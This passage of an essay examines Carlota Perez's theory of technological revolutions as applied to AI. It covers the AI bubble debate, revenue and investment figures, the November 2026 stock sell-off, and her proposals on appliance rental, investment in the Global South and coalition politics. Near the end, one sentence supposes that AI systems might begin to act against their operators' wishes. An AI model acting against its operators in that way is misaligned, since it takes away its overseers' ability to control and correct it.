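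Revenue then grew much faster than many sceptics had expected. The journalist Derek Thompson had relied on Perez's pattern when he called AI a bubble, because he thought revenue could not keep up with spending. He became less sure after late 2025, when AI companies released agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months, and OpenAI reportedly added $1 billion of annualised revenue a week, as Thompson writes in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026).

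The title comes from Paul Kedrosky, an investor Thompson interviewed, who did not change his mind. Kedrosky thinks growth may slow once most software engineers have adopted the new tools, but the debts will remain. He also separates the value of a technology from the value of what investors build. American railway companies eventually abandoned about half the track laid at the mid-nineteenth-century peaks, yet railways made up about 62% of the American stock market in 1900. This is close to Perez's view of bubbles, and it means that AI's usefulness does not show whether a crash is coming.

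The best historical comparison is *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), published in the newsletter of Azeem Azhar, who interviewed Perez in 2019. It draws on a study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had a boom that needed a large physical buildout. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. As in the booms that went bust, investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. But past busts happened where companies had built ahead of paying customers, and Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

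That is good evidence against the simplest bubble story, but it leaves out the data centres still to come. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in all, to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years. If it did not, companies could cancel some of their chip orders. Some of today's revenue may also depend on the boom itself. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) ("Who will burst the AI bubble?"), the investor Ruchir Sharma argued in Foreign Affairs that technology giants fund AI companies that then buy the giants' services. Sharma expects off-balance-sheet leases and other hidden debts to add about $3 trillion over ten years, and thinks rising long-term interest rates could end the boom. His argument is the closest of these to Perez's worry about debt.

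Share prices did fall sharply in November 2026. On 5 November, after voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 index of large companies lost 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose to a record that day, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). On 20 November Nvidia's shares dropped 14%, and the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its recent high. The Nasdaq-100, which holds many technology companies, was briefly down more than 20%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

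These falls are serious but well short of 58%, so the crash that Thornhill predicted had not happened by late November. The Irish Times column *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argues that the longer the investment and the financial engineering behind it continue, the more damage is likely when they end.

The AI boom fits Perez's categories awkwardly. In her theory, financial capital leads a frenzy by backing newcomers, but much of the money for AI has come from the profits of established companies such as Microsoft and Google, which looks more like production capital. As they and others borrow more, the boom comes to resemble her description. It is also uncertain how much a crash would leave for later firms to use cheaply. Buildings and power connections can last for decades, as railway track did, but AI chips become outdated within a few years.

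### What she wants governments to do

Perez thinks capitalism makes big changes only when it faces a major crisis. She named three crises that might force such changes: the disorder that populist leaders create, a financial crisis and climate disasters. But she told Lebdioui that even then nobody can fix the system without understanding how it works. Her programme is a modern version of what she believes leading states did to bring about earlier golden ages, which was to give innovation a direction, restrain powerful companies and spread the gains.

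In the interview, Perez also gives some of the conditions for success. A government that wants to steer business needs enough tax revenue and a competent civil service, so she would rebuild the state before asking much of it. To curb monopolies and reconnect finance with production, the government also needs stable international conditions and some agreement among the national elite. She puts the most weight on spreading the gains, through infrastructure, science, education and health as well as welfare.

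Solar power is her example of how a state can give direction. German policy required grid operators to buy solar electricity at a profitable price. Chinese subsidies and mass production then made the panels cheap. Companies were still seeking profit, but governments had changed where they could find it. The example is a good one, though those governments had a goal that was easy to measure. It would be much harder to decide what a subsidy for socially useful AI should reward.

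Perez considers recent attempts too timid, and calls the European Union's Green Deal and the American Inflation Reduction Act "isolated patches". She says little about AI itself, and proposes no safety tests for AI models or limits on their use. Her programme would affect AI companies mainly through taxes, competition policy and public spending.

### Renting a refrigerator

Perez's most detailed proposal in the interview is that manufacturers rent out household appliances instead of selling them. She says that people in rich countries buy most of their appliances on credit, and that the machines rarely last much longer than the payments. A manufacturer that sells appliances gains when they wear out, but one that rented them out would gain by making them last, because it could keep collecting rent without building replacements. The company would design, maintain and eventually recycle its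 machines, and repairers could 3D-print spare parts from information on the web.

Perez expects this to save materials, give poorer households early, low-cost access to appliances, and create hundreds of thousands of jobs in rich and poor countries. She doubts that every home on the planet could have a refrigerator otherwise.

The scheme's profitability depends heavily on interest rates, because a durable machine costs more at the start. In an example with invented prices, a $500 washing machine lasts seven years and a $900 one lasts twenty. If the rental company borrows at 3%, it must collect about $80 a year to recover the cost of the cheaper machine and $60 for the durable one, excluding repairs. At 8%, the figures are $96 and $92, so the durable machine's advantage almost disappears. The proposal therefore needs the patient finance that Perez wants governments to encourage. Her older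 plan to tax materials instead of wages would also help, by making throwaway machines more expensive and repairs cheaper.

There are reasons for doubt. Many British households used to rent their televisions but stopped once sets became cheap and reliable enough to buy. A refrigerator that lasts forty years may also waste electricity long after more efficient designs appear, unless the company can upgrade it. Perez gives no calculation for her estimate of jobs, and some of the new maintenance jobs would be offset by losses in factories that now make replacement products.

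### Investment in the Global South

Perez thinks China and the West are fighting a trade war that neither can win, because both want to sell to the same rich countries. She wants them to help poorer countries develop, which would create new customers. She sees a "triple opportunity" in this development. Companies could move consumer goods production to the Global South. They could process minerals where they mine them, using renewable energy. The internet could bring work to villages and small towns, so that fewer people would have to move to city slums or emigrate. She says that when people emigrate, their country loses their courage as well as their brains.

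As these countries grew, they would need equipment, infrastructure and advanced services from the North. Perez expects this demand to do for the ICT revolution what mass consumption did for mass production. She advises governments in the South to work out what China and the West each need from them, then negotiate with both. She admits that Brazil can do far more than Lesotho. She says a country can leap to the front rank only when one revolution is maturing and the next is taking shape, as China did in the current revolution.

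Her argument about demand is reasonable, since richer countries do buy more machinery. But voters in the North would have to accept the loss of more factories, when the loss of earlier ones helped to produce the populism she fears. New orders for turbines or machine tools might go to other regions and other workers, as she conceded in her blog series that new jobs might. Also, if AI and robots take over assembly and online services, low wages will attract less investment, and poorer countries could miss both the factories and the internet jobs. Perez did not raise this problem with Lebdioui.

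### The podcast with Acemoglu and the talks in China

In July 2025 Perez discussed AI and work with Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, on *Steering the AI revolution*, a podcast from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The topics CEPS lists include how management models affect inequality and whether the way companies organise work should be a public concern.

Elsewhere the two agree that technology can develop in more than one direction. Perez cited a book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson when she told Lebdioui that a socially beneficial choice is always available. According to MIT News, Acemoglu said on a Financial Times podcast that a better direction is technically feasible and that public debate about it could transform the technology sector. But he was talking about AI itself, which he thinks could help workers communicate and control their own data. Perez wants to redirect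 the whole economy and says much less about how engineers should design AI.

She also gave two talks in 2025 to the Luohan Academy, a research institute founded by the Chinese company Alibaba. Perez lists the June talk as "The World Is at a Turning Point", with a subtitle that offers a choice between extended conflict and a golden age. She titled the December talk "Shaping Technological Revolutions in Turbulent Times", but Luohan Academy's *Frontier Dialogue #17* (2025) billed it as historical lessons for "embracing AI effectively". The organisers also suggested that AI could have a deeper impact than earlier revolutions, because it can go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds.

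As of August 2026, the newest interview Carlota Perez listed was the one with Lebdioui. The 2026 entries on her press page are by others who mention or apply her theory, including several investment writers worried about an AI bubble. Rita McGrath, a management scholar, used the theory to explain why the fashion designer John Galliano was going to Zara. Lü Peng, in an article about robots, took from it the warning that a burst bubble can end a technology that never becomes useful enough. These articles show how popular her theory has become, but they are not evidence of what she thinks about AI in 2026.

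### The dangers she names and the missing political route

Perez complains that the ICT revolution is spreading without direction. She told Lebdioui that it has an "almost 'juvenile'" focus on games, space travel and social media, and now a less juvenile one on military technology. The other dangers she names are extreme inequality, populism, unregulated finance and climate change, and Thornhill reports that she is also concerned about corporate power. She does not discuss AI systems escaping human control in the 2024 essay, the 2025 interview or her remarks in Thornhill's column. She assumes that a government can steer a technology if it decides to. That was a fair assumption about cars and oil, but her programme would need an addition if AI systems began to act against their operators' wishes.

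Perez admitted to Lebdioui that it is hard to see how such a vast change could come about amid powerful finance, international tension and "populist autocrats". Thornhill ends his column with a similar doubt, citing the historian A. J. P. Taylor's observation about the 1848 revolutions that countries can reach a turning point and fail to turn.

Perez replies that the 1930s looked worse. Mussolini, Hitler and Stalin were in power during a depression, and a devastating war followed, yet afterwards blue-collar workers in the North came to enjoy secure and comfortable lives. Her comparison is a good answer to despair but a much less useful guide to action, because that golden age came only after a war that killed tens of millions of people.

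She wants a coalition that would unite scattered progressive movements with most of the public and part of the capitalist class, and would offer people a better life instead of asking for sacrifices. She thinks environmentalists lost workers' support by starting with electric cars instead of insulated homes and cheaper appliances. This is sensible campaign advice, but she does not say which parties or leaders would adopt it. She makes the same complaint about the degrowth movement, which wants rich countries to produce and consume less. She says its supporters cannot explain who would back or lead their programme.

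The American voters who backed limits on data centres in November 2026 were at least trying to shape the technology. But voting to restrict construction does not amount to support for the taxes, training and public investment that Perez wants.
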